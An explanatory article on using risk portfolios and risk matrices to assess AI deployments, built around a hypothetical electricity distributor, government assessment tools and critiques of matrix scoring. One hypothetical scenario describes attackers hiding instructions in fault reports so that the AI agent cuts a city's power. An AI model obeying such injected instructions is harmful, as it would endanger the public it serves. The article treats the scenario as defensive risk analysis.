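# Risk Portfolios and Risk Matrices for AI Deployments: Listing and Scoring Catastrophic Scenarios over Short, Medium and Long Horizons

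## What a risk portfolio and a risk matrix are

A risk portfolio is an organisation's written set of scenarios in which a project could lead to harm. A risk matrix is a grid for sorting those scenarios, with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating such as "low" or "extreme" in each cell. Finance, aviation and nuclear power have long assessed risks in this way. An organisation about to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system can use the same method to decide which failures it has to prevent and whether the project should go ahead.

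Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risk management* (2018), guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that practitioners usually cite as ISO 31000. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Safety engineers use a narrower definition, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the narrower definition, which also fits a list of catastrophes, because the paper is about harm to people.

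### An electricity distributor and its AI agent

A hypothetical electricity distributor runs the local wires to 800,000 homes. It plans to use an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent will schedule repair crews and remotely open and close circuits to isolate faults and restore supply. Before the board votes, the staff list ways this could go wrong. Three of their entries follow.

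- **Live-line accident (within two years).** A crew runs late and nobody updates the work record. The agent treats the line as clear and closes the circuit, and the current kills two workers.
- **Heatwave attack (within five years).** An attacker hides instructions in fault reports that the agent reads. During a heatwave the agent cuts power to most of a city for two days, and 80 people die.
- **Lost-skills blackout (within ten years).** Neighbouring distributors have bought the same agent, and all of them have let go most of the engineers who could switch circuits by hand. A faulty update disables every agent at once. A whole region goes without power for weeks and several thousand people die.

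Each entry in the portfolio is a scenario that describes a chain of events leading from the use of the system to a specified harm. "Cyber risk" would not qualify, because nobody could estimate its likelihood or work out what would stop it.

Severity is the size of the harm at the end of the chain. Likelihood is the chance that the chain happens, and ISO allows people to express it in words or numbers, based on measurement or judgement. Likelihood means little without a horizon, the period over which someone judges it. Suppose the heatwave attack has a constant 2% chance of happening in any one year. The chance of at least one attack in *n* years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so the same danger has a likelihood of about 4% over two years, just under 10% over five and 18% over ten.

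Here is the distributor's matrix for a ten-year horizon. The bands are invented, and so are the estimates behind it, which are 30% for the live-line accident, 18% for the heatwave attack and 3% for the lost-skills blackout.

| Chance over ten years | Up to 50 deaths | 51 to 1,000 deaths | More than 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | High: live-line accident | Extreme: heatwave attack | Extreme |
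| 1% to 10% | Medium | High | Extreme: lost-skills blackout |
| Under 1% | Low | Medium | High |

A two-year matrix with the same bands would look different. At a constant yearly rate the live-line accident falls to about 7% and a "medium" rating, and the heatwave attack falls to 4% and "high". The blackout drops to the bottom row, since for the next two years the company still employs people who can switch by hand. A board that saw only the two-year grid would have little reason to ask about staffing in year eight. (The cells are also coarse enough to hold very unequal risks, one of several mathematical faults in the method.)

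These ratings describe inherent risk, the level before the distributor applies any safeguards. If an engineer has to confirm every switching action, the live-line accident becomes less likely, and the new, lower rating is the residual risk. Recording both is useful because the gap between them shows how much of the risk reduction depends on the safeguard working. ISO notes that controls do not always have the effect people assumed.

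The list is called a portfolio because its entries also need to be read together. Losing the engineers who can switch by hand makes the ten-year blackout possible. It would also lengthen the outage after a heatwave attack, because fewer people could restore supply while the agent was out of action. Staff who scored each scenario alone would miss this. ISO advises organisations to decide, before they start scoring, how they will treat combinations and sequences of risks.

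### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Published definitions of "catastrophic" differ by several orders of magnitude. A low threshold appears in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. In a survey of 272 experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set the bar at more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, with separate descriptions for harms that resist counting, such as damage to democratic norms. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, use the word loosely for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and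 political order. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.)

The 80 deaths in the heatwave attack are above California's number but far below the other two. So the same scenario could fall in the worst column of one organisation's matrix and a middle column of another's, even if both organisations agree on the facts.

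The two thresholds also differ in how they weigh people against money. The survey's threshold is 20,000 times California's when measured in people but only 100 times when measured in money. California's pair of figures works out to $20 million of damage per casualty, and the survey's to $100,000 per death. Nobody designed either pair as an exchange rate between lives and money, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the descriptions at a given level of their scale may not be equivalent. But a team that copies somebody else's severity scale also copies its ratio of damage to deaths, which affects which scenarios rank highest. The distributor can choose its own threshold, provided that it prints the number in the column heading.

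### The three stages, and what should follow them

ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Before these steps, the organisation decides how much risk it is prepared to take and how it will measure likelihood and consequences. A team that sets these criteria after seeing the scores can too easily fit them to the answer it wanted.

*Identification* means finding and describing the risks. ISO advises organisations to include risks whether or not they control the sources, so the attacker and the vendor's faulty update both belong on the distributor's list. The result is usually a risk register, a running record of the scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also include the scope, the assumptions, the method used to produce the list and a history of changes, so that an outsider can later see what the team considered and when.

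*Analysis* means working out how each scenario would unfold, how likely it is, and which existing safeguards could stop it. For the live-line accident, the staff would check how often work records lag behind the crews' work and whether a physical lock on the circuit would block a command from the agent. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several techniques.

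*Evaluation* means comparing the results with the criteria. Koessler and Schuett place the risk matrix at this stage and strongly recommend it to companies trying to build AGI because it lets them compare and prioritise risks. The comparison can lead an organisation to do nothing more, study the risk further, keep its existing controls or consider new ones. It can also lead the organisation to reconsider its objectives. For example, the distributor might find that nearly all the danger comes from switching circuits, and then buy only the part of the system that schedules crews.

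The next step is treatment, ISO's word for doing something about a risk. An organisation can remove the source of the risk, reduce its likelihood, soften its consequences, share it through insurance or a contract, knowingly keep it, or decide not to start the activity. These options are not equal when lives are at stake, because insurance would compensate the distributor after a blackout without making the blackout any less deadly. Ziosi and colleagues leave transfer and acceptance out of their account of mitigation for that reason. Treatments can also create new risks. For example, requiring an engineer to confirm every switching action will slow the restoration of supply in a storm, when hundreds of faults arrive within the hour.

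Every risk then needs an owner, whom ISO describes as someone with "the accountability and authority to manage risk". Organisations can easily forget the authority. If the distributor names its head of control-room operations as owner of the heatwave attack risk, that person must be able to disconnect the agent without first asking the executive who bought it.

Review is the last stage, after which the process repeats. The distributor could sensibly review its risks on fixed dates and whenever the agent is updated. Where no treatment reduces a risk enough, ISO advises recording it and keeping it under review. This is weak advice for a catastrophic risk, because review alone doesn't prevent the catastrophe. Deciding not to start or continue the activity is more useful in such cases. A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is at the committee-draft stage and will replace the 2018 text.

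### Why AI makes identification hard

The distributor has decades of records on failed transformers and fallen trees. Industries with such long records can set numerical limits. Under US aviation guidance cited by Ziosi and colleagues, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A new AI agent has almost no loss history. Ziosi and colleagues point to public databases of AI incidents as a partial substitute, but warn that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent publicized cases and miss the most probable or most severe ones. There is even less data on catastrophes. Koessler and Schuett observed in 2023 that no empirical data existed on catastrophic risks from AI, though some existed on what might cause them.

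A second difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no closed list of functions. An engineer can list the ways a circuit breaker might fail at its one job, but a model's behaviour depends on the instructions it receives and the tools it can reach. The staff therefore have to consider unintended uses and deliberate misuse as well as the job they bought the agent to do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Developers also often assess a model early in its life, while many harms appear only after somebody has built it into a product and deployed it at scale. In the distributor's case, neither party could write the full list alone, because the developer has never seen the switching system and the distributor has never seen the training process.

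AI systems also change quickly. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review that followed the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, says that even developers often find it difficult to predict how their models will acquire capabilities. According to Computer Weekly, the report adds that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remains limited for the vast majority of risks. Over five years, the vendor may well replace the model inside the agent several times, so the staff are partly writing scenarios about a product that does not exist yet. Safeguards change as well, and some have no sustained record of use outside the laboratory. Koessler and Schuett recommend writing separate scenarios for different timeframes, from the next few months to several years. This keeps the team from planning only for today's model, though it does not make the distant scenarios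 any more certain.

### Why the list comes first

A proposal to deploy an AI system normally includes a budget and an estimate of the savings. If no one writes down how the system could fail, the board has no failure to discuss and can approve a project with a fatal weakness, even when no one has lied. Directors can dispute an estimate of 18%, or ask who is responsible for the risk of the heatwave attack, only if a written list includes that estimate and that scenario.

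The distributor can decline to start with little loss before it signs a contract. Once it has dismissed the engineers who switched circuits by hand, it has to hire and train a new team to go back, and the lost-skills blackout scenario is already under way.

Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, 98% of whom agreed that such companies should assess risks before deployment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found gaps in practice when it examined 17 official assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure, including energy and water. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checks each assessment for six basic activities. All 17 identified uses of AI in their sector, and 16 fully covered the step of identifying safeguards. Only one gave the likelihood of the risks it described. None measured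 both likelihood and harm, so no agency could fully match its safeguards to its risks.

The agencies knew where AI would be used and had ideas for making it safer, but they lacked the ranking they needed to decide which idea to fund first. They had only 90 days for the work, and GAO put much of the blame on the Department of Homeland Security, whose initial guidance did not fully cover the six activities. A revised template in August 2024 still did not fully address likelihood. GAO recommended that the department close the gaps quickly, but in February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of March 31, 2027. The audit examined how complete the documents were, so it cannot show that a fuller assessment would have prevented an accident.

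## Rating one project: the Australian Government's AI impact assessment tool

The US agencies in the GAO audit had many ideas for safeguards but almost no estimates of likelihood. Australian federal agencies must estimate likelihood, because the AI impact assessment tool they have to fill in includes a risk matrix. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets federal policy on government technology, published the tool in December 2025.

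Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool* limits the duty to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are mostly federal departments and agencies. The hypothetical electricity distributor would not have to use the tool but could choose to, and the distributor's three scenarios are a fair test of how well the tool assesses catastrophic risks.

### Which projects need an assessment, and when

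An agency assesses one "use case" at a time, meaning one application of AI to one purpose. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a use case is in scope if any of the following is true:

- its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups;
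- it will materially influence administrative decisions;
- the public may deal with the AI directly, or feel a significant impact from it, with no human review;
- it will use personal, sensitive or security-classified information;
- the Digital Transformation Agency has directed that it counts as elevated risk.

The distributor's agent would qualify under the first criterion alone. Critical infrastructure is also one of seven areas, including health and policing, where agencies should consider scope carefully, although projects in these areas are not automatically high-risk. The Digital Transformation Agency exempts early experiments that harm nobody, add no privacy or security risk and don't commit the agency running them to anything.

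The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, part of the government's AI policy, must be started at the design stage. Before deployment, the agency must finish the assessment and apply the safeguards it has agreed to. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the requirement for in-scope projects, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with AI they already use.

### Eight questions and five levels of harm

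In the first sections of the form, an assessing officer describes the problem, the people the project could affect and any alternatives that don't involve AI. For the distributor, ordinary scheduling software is an obvious alternative for the half of the job that doesn't involve circuits. The assessing officer can come from the team that wants the project, but a second officer with suitable authority has to approve the ratings.

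Then come eight questions, each about one kind of risk. For each of them the officer picks one of five consequence levels ("consequence" is the tool's word for severity). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* describes every level for every question. In condensed form:

| Risk | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to government services | Brief glitch, no real barrier | Short-term difficulty for some people | Considerable difficulty for a modest number of users | Ongoing delays, worst for vulnerable groups | Most users affected; essential services out for extended periods |
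| Unfair discrimination | Negligible | Isolated cases, few people | Noticeable harm to certain people or groups | Major harm to several communities | Severe harm across a broad part of the population |
| Stereotyping | Mild and short-lived | Isolated cases, some concern | Public discomfort and criticism | Widespread, with public outcry | Pervasive, with severe harm to several communities |
| Harm to people, organisations or the environment | Glitches, no real harm | Mild effects, manageable costs | Noticeable effects on the public, business losses, obvious pollution | Significant and perhaps lasting public harm, layoffs, loss of biodiversity | Profound harm to broad segments of the public, lasting economic damage, irreversible damage to ecosystems |
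| Privacy | Handling error, nothing sensitive exposed | Limited data on a small group | Moderate amount of sensitive data | Serious misuse of data on a large part of the population | Possible exposure of a vast number of people, with severe harm |
| Security of the data | Lapse without misuse | A small number of records | Moderate volume of sensitive data | Extensive unauthorised access | Massive breach with severe effects on national security and public safety |
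| Security of the AI system | Bugs, promptly fixed | Limited exploitation of weaknesses | Leak or intrusion in a contained part | Design flaws lead to major breaches | Widespread breaches that endanger national security or public safety |
| Reputation of government | Negligible damage | Brief public concern | Public dissatisfaction | Widespread scepticism, high-profile bad press | Profound distrust; the minister loses confidence in the agency |

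The top band, "severe", includes profound harm to broad segments of the public. That would cover the loss of power to a whole region, and because there is no higher band, it would also have to cover a disaster that killed a million people. The appendix has no figures for deaths, injuries or dollars at any level, and no mention of death at all. The word "catastrophic" appears once, in the row on reputation, where it describes a management failure as the government and the opposition would see it.

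Most of the severe entries are also written on the assumption that the government will still be there to put things right, through reforms, public apologies, an emergency response or long-term support for victims. They describe a very bad public scandal, which is a reasonable worst case for an AI system that sorts grant applications. For an AI system that controls a power grid, the severe band has to cover everything from a minister's loss of confidence to thousands of deaths.

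### The matrix and what each rating requires

Next, the officer picks one of five likelihood levels and reads off a rating. The grid below, with the axes swapped, comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*. The same grid appears in the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, part of a draft that agencies piloted in 2024. (Anyone using it for a real project should check the cells against the current template.)

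| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Any risk with major or severe consequences is rated at least medium, so no agency can pass it at this stage without further scrutiny. But a rare event is never rated above medium, however many people it would kill.

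The first rating is for inherent risk, although the guidance counts standard controls as already in place. If people are unsure or disagree about a rating, they must choose the higher one. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the rating for the whole project, so low ratings cannot offset a high one.

| Overall inherent rating | What follows |
|---|---|
| Low | The approving officer can end the assessment and let the project proceed, with plans for monitoring. |
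| Medium | The agency completes the full assessment, changes the project's scope or function until every risk is low, or drops the project. It should consider oversight by a board or a senior executive. |
| High | The same choices apply, but oversight by a board or senior executive is compulsory. The agency's accountable official must receive the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the residual risks. If the agency deploys the system, it must report the project to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every 12 months. |

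Whatever the rating, the agency must enter an in-scope project in an internal register, monitor it after deployment, and recheck the assessment when the project's scope, usage or operation changes materially. It should also watch for changes made by others, such as a vendor's update.

The full assessment covers fairness, safety, privacy, transparency, people's ability to challenge decisions, human rights and accountability. Safety matters most to the distributor. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests setting acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable" for each harm. A criterion for the live-line accident might be that the agent never closes a circuit in 10,000 simulated jobs where the work record is out of date. Agencies buying a system should also find out how the supplier handles new versions and what controls the agency will have if the system malfunctions. The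 distributor would want both answers in the contract.

At the end, the officer lists every medium or high risk again, with its safeguards, and gives the project a residual rating. The oversight duties still depend on the inherent rating, so an agency cannot escape the yearly review by promising good safeguards. This is sensible, because safeguards often work less well than expected. But the policy sets no residual rating at which an agency has to stop, so an agency could record a high residual risk, show it to its board and still deploy the system.

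### Rating the distributor's three scenarios

The distributor has to decide what the grid's likelihood words mean before using it. The *Risk assessment for use of AI* page gives no percentages and refers agencies to their existing risk frameworks. Suppose the staff judge likelihood over ten years and call anything under 5% rare, 5% to 20% unlikely, 20% to 50% possible, 50% to 90% likely, and anything higher almost certain.

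**Live-line accident.** The staff estimate the likelihood at 30%, which makes it "possible". The consequence is harder to rate because the descriptions of general harm are about the public and businesses, and the victims here are two of the company's own workers. Two deaths are more than a mild effect, so the choice is between "moderate", which would give a medium rating, and "major", which would give a high one. Death is permanent, which favours "major", and the rule is to choose the higher rating, so the accident is rated high.

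The **heatwave attack** belongs under two of the eight questions, general harm and the security of the AI system. Eighty deaths and a city without power for two days fit "severe" under both, because the attack harms a broad segment of the public and endangers public safety. Its probability of 18% counts as "unlikely", and the combined rating is high.

The **lost-skills blackout** would kill several thousand people, which is "severe" on any reading. The estimate of 3% makes it "rare", so its rating is medium, and it ranks below the scenario that would kill two people. The staff can avoid this result only by admitting how uncertain the 3% is. If the true figure could easily be 6%, they are unsure of the rating, and the blackout becomes high as well.

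Now add safeguards. An engineer will confirm every switching action, and the company will keep and drill a team that can switch by hand.

| Scenario | Consequence | Likelihood over ten years | Inherent rating | Likelihood with safeguards | Residual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-line accident | Major | Possible | High | Unlikely | Medium |
| Heatwave attack | Severe | Unlikely | High | Rare | Medium |
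| Lost-skills blackout | Severe | Rare, perhaps unlikely | Medium, or high if in doubt | Rare | Medium |

As the last row shows, if the staff had settled on "rare" at the start, the blackout would be rated medium both before and after the company paid for the hand-switching team. Even if the team cut the danger by nine-tenths, the form would show no improvement, and a finance director who read only the ratings could reasonably question the expense.

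The form also has no natural place to list the three scenarios separately. All three fall under the question about harm to people, organisations and the environment, which takes only one rating. An officer could enter "high" because of the live-line accident, explain that rating well, and never mention the blackout. The distributor should therefore rate each scenario separately on the grid and keep the list of ratings with the form.

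A project's rating also depends on the period its likelihoods cover. The guidance tells officers to be clear about their assumptions, and to gather information on how long an impact would last and whether people could reverse it, but its rating instructions don't require officers to state that period. Suppose another team at the distributor applies the same percentage bands over two years. At the two-year estimates of 7% and 4%, the live-line accident is "unlikely" and the heatwave attack "rare". The blackout stays rare. Every risk is now rated medium, and so is the project, though nobody has changed an estimate of the underlying danger. Board oversight becomes optional, and the yearly review and the report to the Digital Transformation Agency are no longer required. Adding a box for the period would at least show which one the team had chosen.

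Re-validation only partly makes up for this. The blackout becomes possible because the company gradually loses its switching engineers, and a manager could in good faith regard that as a staffing matter rather than a material change to the AI project.

The blackout is also so large because the neighbouring distributors bought the same agent. Each would assess its own use and could truthfully write that its failure would affect only its own customers, so no form would describe a loss of power across the whole region. The Digital Transformation Agency receives reports of high-risk projects, so it might notice a pattern like this among federal agencies, but the assessment rules do not require anyone to combine the reports. To rate the risk of loss on the scale of a society, somebody has to assess the organisations' shared dependence on the same system.

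### New South Wales takes the judgement away

New South Wales agencies used to judge their own level of risk, in an assessment that could take more than 40 hours. The replacement has 16 questions and takes about 15 minutes, according to the NSW Government. Agencies answer questions about matters such as the system's autonomy, its data and the decisions it influences, and the tool calculates the risk level. Apolitical, a network for public servants, explains that the answers also generate a list of mandatory checks, which the agency cannot alter. Systems rated high or critical go to the state's AI Review Committee for independent review.

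The tool has no likelihood axis. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped refine and test the tool, and its *Building trust in government AI* describes how the scoring works. The designers separated *intrinsic* risks, which would exist whether software or a person did the task, from *design* risks, which engineers can reduce. Intrinsic risk depends on the system's purpose, who it affects and whether the harm is irreversible. Design risk depends on seven other factors, including human override, security and people's chances of getting a mistake corrected.

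The scoring has four layers. One makes a project high-risk by default if it inherently involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or if the harm could be irreversible. Another flags dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. A "safety net" is meant to catch high risks that those rules missed, and a cumulative score then provides a cross-check. Checking for combinations is an advantage over the federal grid, where an officer rates each risk separately.

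The distributor's agent would presumably be high-risk at the first layer, because a wrong command can kill someone. Neither the choice of horizon nor an optimistic guess about likelihood would change that. This is a strong argument for the New South Wales approach when a system is of a new kind and has almost no loss history.

The drawback is that the result doesn't rank systems or scenarios. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services as its worked example of a high-risk system. A chatbot and an agent that can black out a city may both need outside review, but a board told only that both were "high" couldn't tell which needed more attention, or which of the agent's three scenarios to address first. The state's workbook does include more detailed questions that identify specific risks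 and match them with safeguards. Apolitical describes these questions as optional but recommended.

Automatic scoring doesn't remove human error either. An officer who wrongly answers that a person can always override the agent will get a wrong rating. CSIRO reports testing the tool on more than 2,400 use cases, including 20 reference cases with known risk levels, and says the results matched expectations. The article gives no error rate, and 20 reference cases are not many for a tool that covers every use of AI in a state government.

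### What happens when agencies fill in the forms

The US audit is good evidence that the design of a template matters. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies a template with sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the safeguards, but according to GAO the template had no instructions to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or match safeguards to risks. The finished assessments had the same gaps. Fifteen of the 17 fully documented the method, but 7 only partly matched safeguards to risks and 10 didn't match them at all. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but didn't name any.

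The missing template sections are only part of the explanation, because most of the agencies also complained that they lacked data on AI uses and risks. But an agency with poor data can still write down a rough estimate and explain its doubts, and is much more likely to do so if the form has a space for it.

The department was slow to add that space. A framework it issued in November 2024 covered impact but again omitted likelihood. The department told GAO that further guidance would be ready by March 31, 2025. That month, an executive order prompted a review of federal preparedness policy, and the department paused the related work on critical infrastructure, according to GAO. The target is now March 2027, two years later than first planned.

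From September to November 2024, 21 agencies volunteered to test the Australian Government's draft AI impact assessment tool, which asks for a risk rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports 43 assessments. Of these, 22 ended at the first stage with low ratings, 14 went further, and agencies did not give the outcome of the other 7. Only 2 projects in the pilot had a high rating. None of the 14 longer assessments was finished, and none completed the legal review. No project changed enough to trigger a reassessment, so the pilot did not test the reassessment procedure.

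The agencies that took part mostly thought the exercise was worthwhile. In about two-thirds of the 23 survey responses, agencies said it had revealed risks that existing processes would have missed, and in 41% they said it had led to changes in the project. The second figure is more impressive because the purpose of an assessment is to affect what people build. But it comes from about nine responses, and nearly all the projects were simple and at an early stage.

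Rating the risks was the hardest part. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses listed it as a particularly challenging section. The draft told staff to rate each risk after taking safeguards into account, so they had to judge the danger and the safeguard at once. The 2025 tool therefore starts with inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards. Participants also observed that officers "don't know what they don't know", and changing the grid will not fix that.

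The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that some staff may have rated risky projects as low because they knew too little about AI. Yet it cites the 2 high ratings in concluding that the pilot gave no strong evidence for central oversight of high-risk projects. If staff were failing to recognise dangerous projects, those 2 ratings are poor evidence of how many there were. The pilot studied how agencies completed the form and did not test whether their ratings were right. The distributor could begin to test this with fairly little effort by having two teams rate the same scenarios independently and comparing the results.

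## What a five-by-five matrix can and cannot rank

On the Australian Government's grid, the electricity distributor's staff rated the live-line accident high and the lost-skills blackout medium. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its death toll reverses that order. The accident has a 30% chance of killing two people, which gives 0.6 expected deaths, the average toll if the same ten years could be repeated many times. The blackout has a 3% chance of killing several thousand people, which gives 90 expected deaths even if the toll is only 3,000. The staff used the grid as intended, but they gave the blackout the lower rating even though its expected toll is at least 150 times as high.

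Risk matrices spread partly through military safety standards. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, names the US Military Standard 882C among the documents that led organisations and consultants to adopt the matrices. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reprints a British example from Defence Standard 00-56, with classes from A (the most serious) to D. In that matrix, a catastrophic accident rated "incredible" gets a C, and so does a negligible accident rated "probable".

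*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under the US standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

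### What consistency demands of the colours

Cox asked how people would have to colour a grid for the colours to agree with a numerical measure of risk, namely likelihood multiplied by severity, with each running from 0 to 1. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proof, sets out three conditions:

- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red (top-rated) cell is larger than every risk in a green (bottom-rated) cell.
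- *Betweenness*: a small rise in likelihood and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
- *Consistent colouring*: risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, so Cox enforces it only for red and green.

These rule out most grids, even though they sound undemanding. Under them, a red cell cannot share a side with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers severities from 0.4 to 0.6, a red cell covers 0.6 to 0.8, and both cover likelihoods from 0.2 to 0.4. Multiplying severity by likelihood, a risk in the green cell at 0.59 and 0.39 comes to 0.23, while a risk in the red cell at 0.61 and 0.21 comes to only 0.13, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher. Such reversals occur along any shared side, because lines of equal risk slope downwards across the grid while the sides of cells are vertical or horizontal.

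The lowest band of likelihood or severity also cannot contain a red cell. Those bands run down to zero, so every cell in them includes some risks of almost no size.

Adding the other two conditions gives Cox's theorem. All cells in the two lowest bands must be green, and no cell in the next band up on either axis may be red. For a three-colour grid with four equal bands on each side, only one colouring is left:

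| Likelihood | Lowest severity | Second band | Third band | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 100% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 50% to 75% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 25% to 50% | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0% to 25% | Green | Green | Green | Green |

A three-by-three grid also has just one permissible colouring, and according to Krisper a five-by-five grid has two.

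In this table, a 24% chance of the worst outcome on the scale is green. No sensible board would accept that for a disaster, so equal bands are a poor choice for catastrophic risks. Narrower bands at the bottom help, but the lowest one still reaches zero, which is a good reason for the Australian grid to cap rare events at "medium". If "rare" includes events with almost no chance of happening, rating rare events "high" would put some trivial risks above serious ones. Applied strictly, Cox's theorem would go further and require a "low" rating even for a rare, severe event.

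A board may still want that corner red out of caution, which is defensible as long as nobody then treats the colours as a ranking by size.

### Ties, and how much a cell can hold

The most quoted claim in Cox's paper is that typical matrices "can correctly and unambiguously compare" only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. This means that the colours seldom establish beyond doubt which of two hazards poses the greater risk, though readers can easily take it to mean that matrices rank nine pairs in ten wrongly.

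The permissible three-by-three grid has five green cells, three yellow and one red. If hazards are spread evenly over it, about 12% of pairs consist of one red and one green, and weak consistency guarantees that their order is right. Another 43% have the same colour, so the grid does not rank them. In the remaining 44% or so, one hazard is yellow and the other is not. Most of those pairs are in the right order and a few are reversed. Ties are therefore a much bigger problem than errors in this case, though real hazards are not spread evenly.

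Risks that tie in a matrix can be extremely unequal, which Cox calls range compression. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that when each band covers a factor of ten, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. Each colour covers several cells, so risks that share a colour can differ even more. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) rated 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The infections in the low category had calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

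### A reversal with very large numbers

Many organisations give each band a number and multiply the two numbers. Here is an illustrative scheme of that kind.

| Score | Likelihood over ten years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | 0 to 9 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | 10 to 99 |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | 100 to 999 |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | 1,000 to 9,999 |
| 5 | Over 50% | 10,000 or more |

This works well for the distributor. The live-line accident scores 4, the heatwave attack 6 and the lost-skills blackout 8, and ranking them by expected deaths gives the same order.

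Of two larger risks, X has a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people, and Y has a 0.9% chance of killing 100 million. X's expected toll is 20 deaths, and it scores 8 because it is in band 2 for likelihood and band 4 for severity. Y's expected toll is 900,000 deaths, but it scores only 5 because it is in bands 1 and 5. Y therefore ranks below X, although its expected toll is 45,000 times as large, and also below the heatwave attack, which would kill 80.

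Risks can be compared by more than expected deaths. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that any measure of risk also has to include how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, which a two-axis grid leaves out. Including this would give a board that especially dreads mass death even more reason to put Y first.

Multiplying the scores is part of the problem, because they are ordinal and give only an order, like finishing places in a race. A score of 4 is worse than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. From X to Y, the severity score rises by a quarter while the number of deaths rises 100,000-fold. Krisper points out that few people would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that multiplying them looks reasonable once someone has replaced them with 3 and 2.

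Specialists multiply ordinal ratings even though they know about this problem. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a medical-physics document, relies on scores made by multiplying three such ratings, although it states that the multiplication lacks "formal validity" and that the result is not reliably suited to setting priorities.

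Logarithmic bands solve much of this problem. If every band on both axes covers a factor of ten, moving up one band always means roughly ten times as much. People should then add the scores, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a grid from International Maritime Organization guidelines that works this way. Each cell still covers a factor of 100, but a risk whose total is at least two points higher than another's is certainly larger.

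On such a grid, Y is one band below X for likelihood and five bands above it for severity, so its total is four points higher and Y correctly ranks higher. This works only if the severity scale extends to 100 million deaths. If it stops at "10,000 or more", Y is only one band above X for severity, and the two risks tie.

### When the worst outcomes are also the rarest

Cox argues that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises, because a person choosing at random would do better.

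His example uses a two-by-two grid, split at 0.5 on each axis. Hazards high on both axes are rated high-risk, those low on both are rated low-risk, and the rest are rated medium. Suppose that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 then has a likelihood of 0.15, so its risk is 0.09 and its rating is medium. A hazard with severity 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35, so its risk is 0.14 and its rating is low. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller risk than every low one, so the grid always ranks such a pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

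Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many of the settings where people use risk matrices, because decades of safety work have made the most serious hazards rarer. A list of AI catastrophes will usually have it too, with many small failures and a few unlikely disasters.

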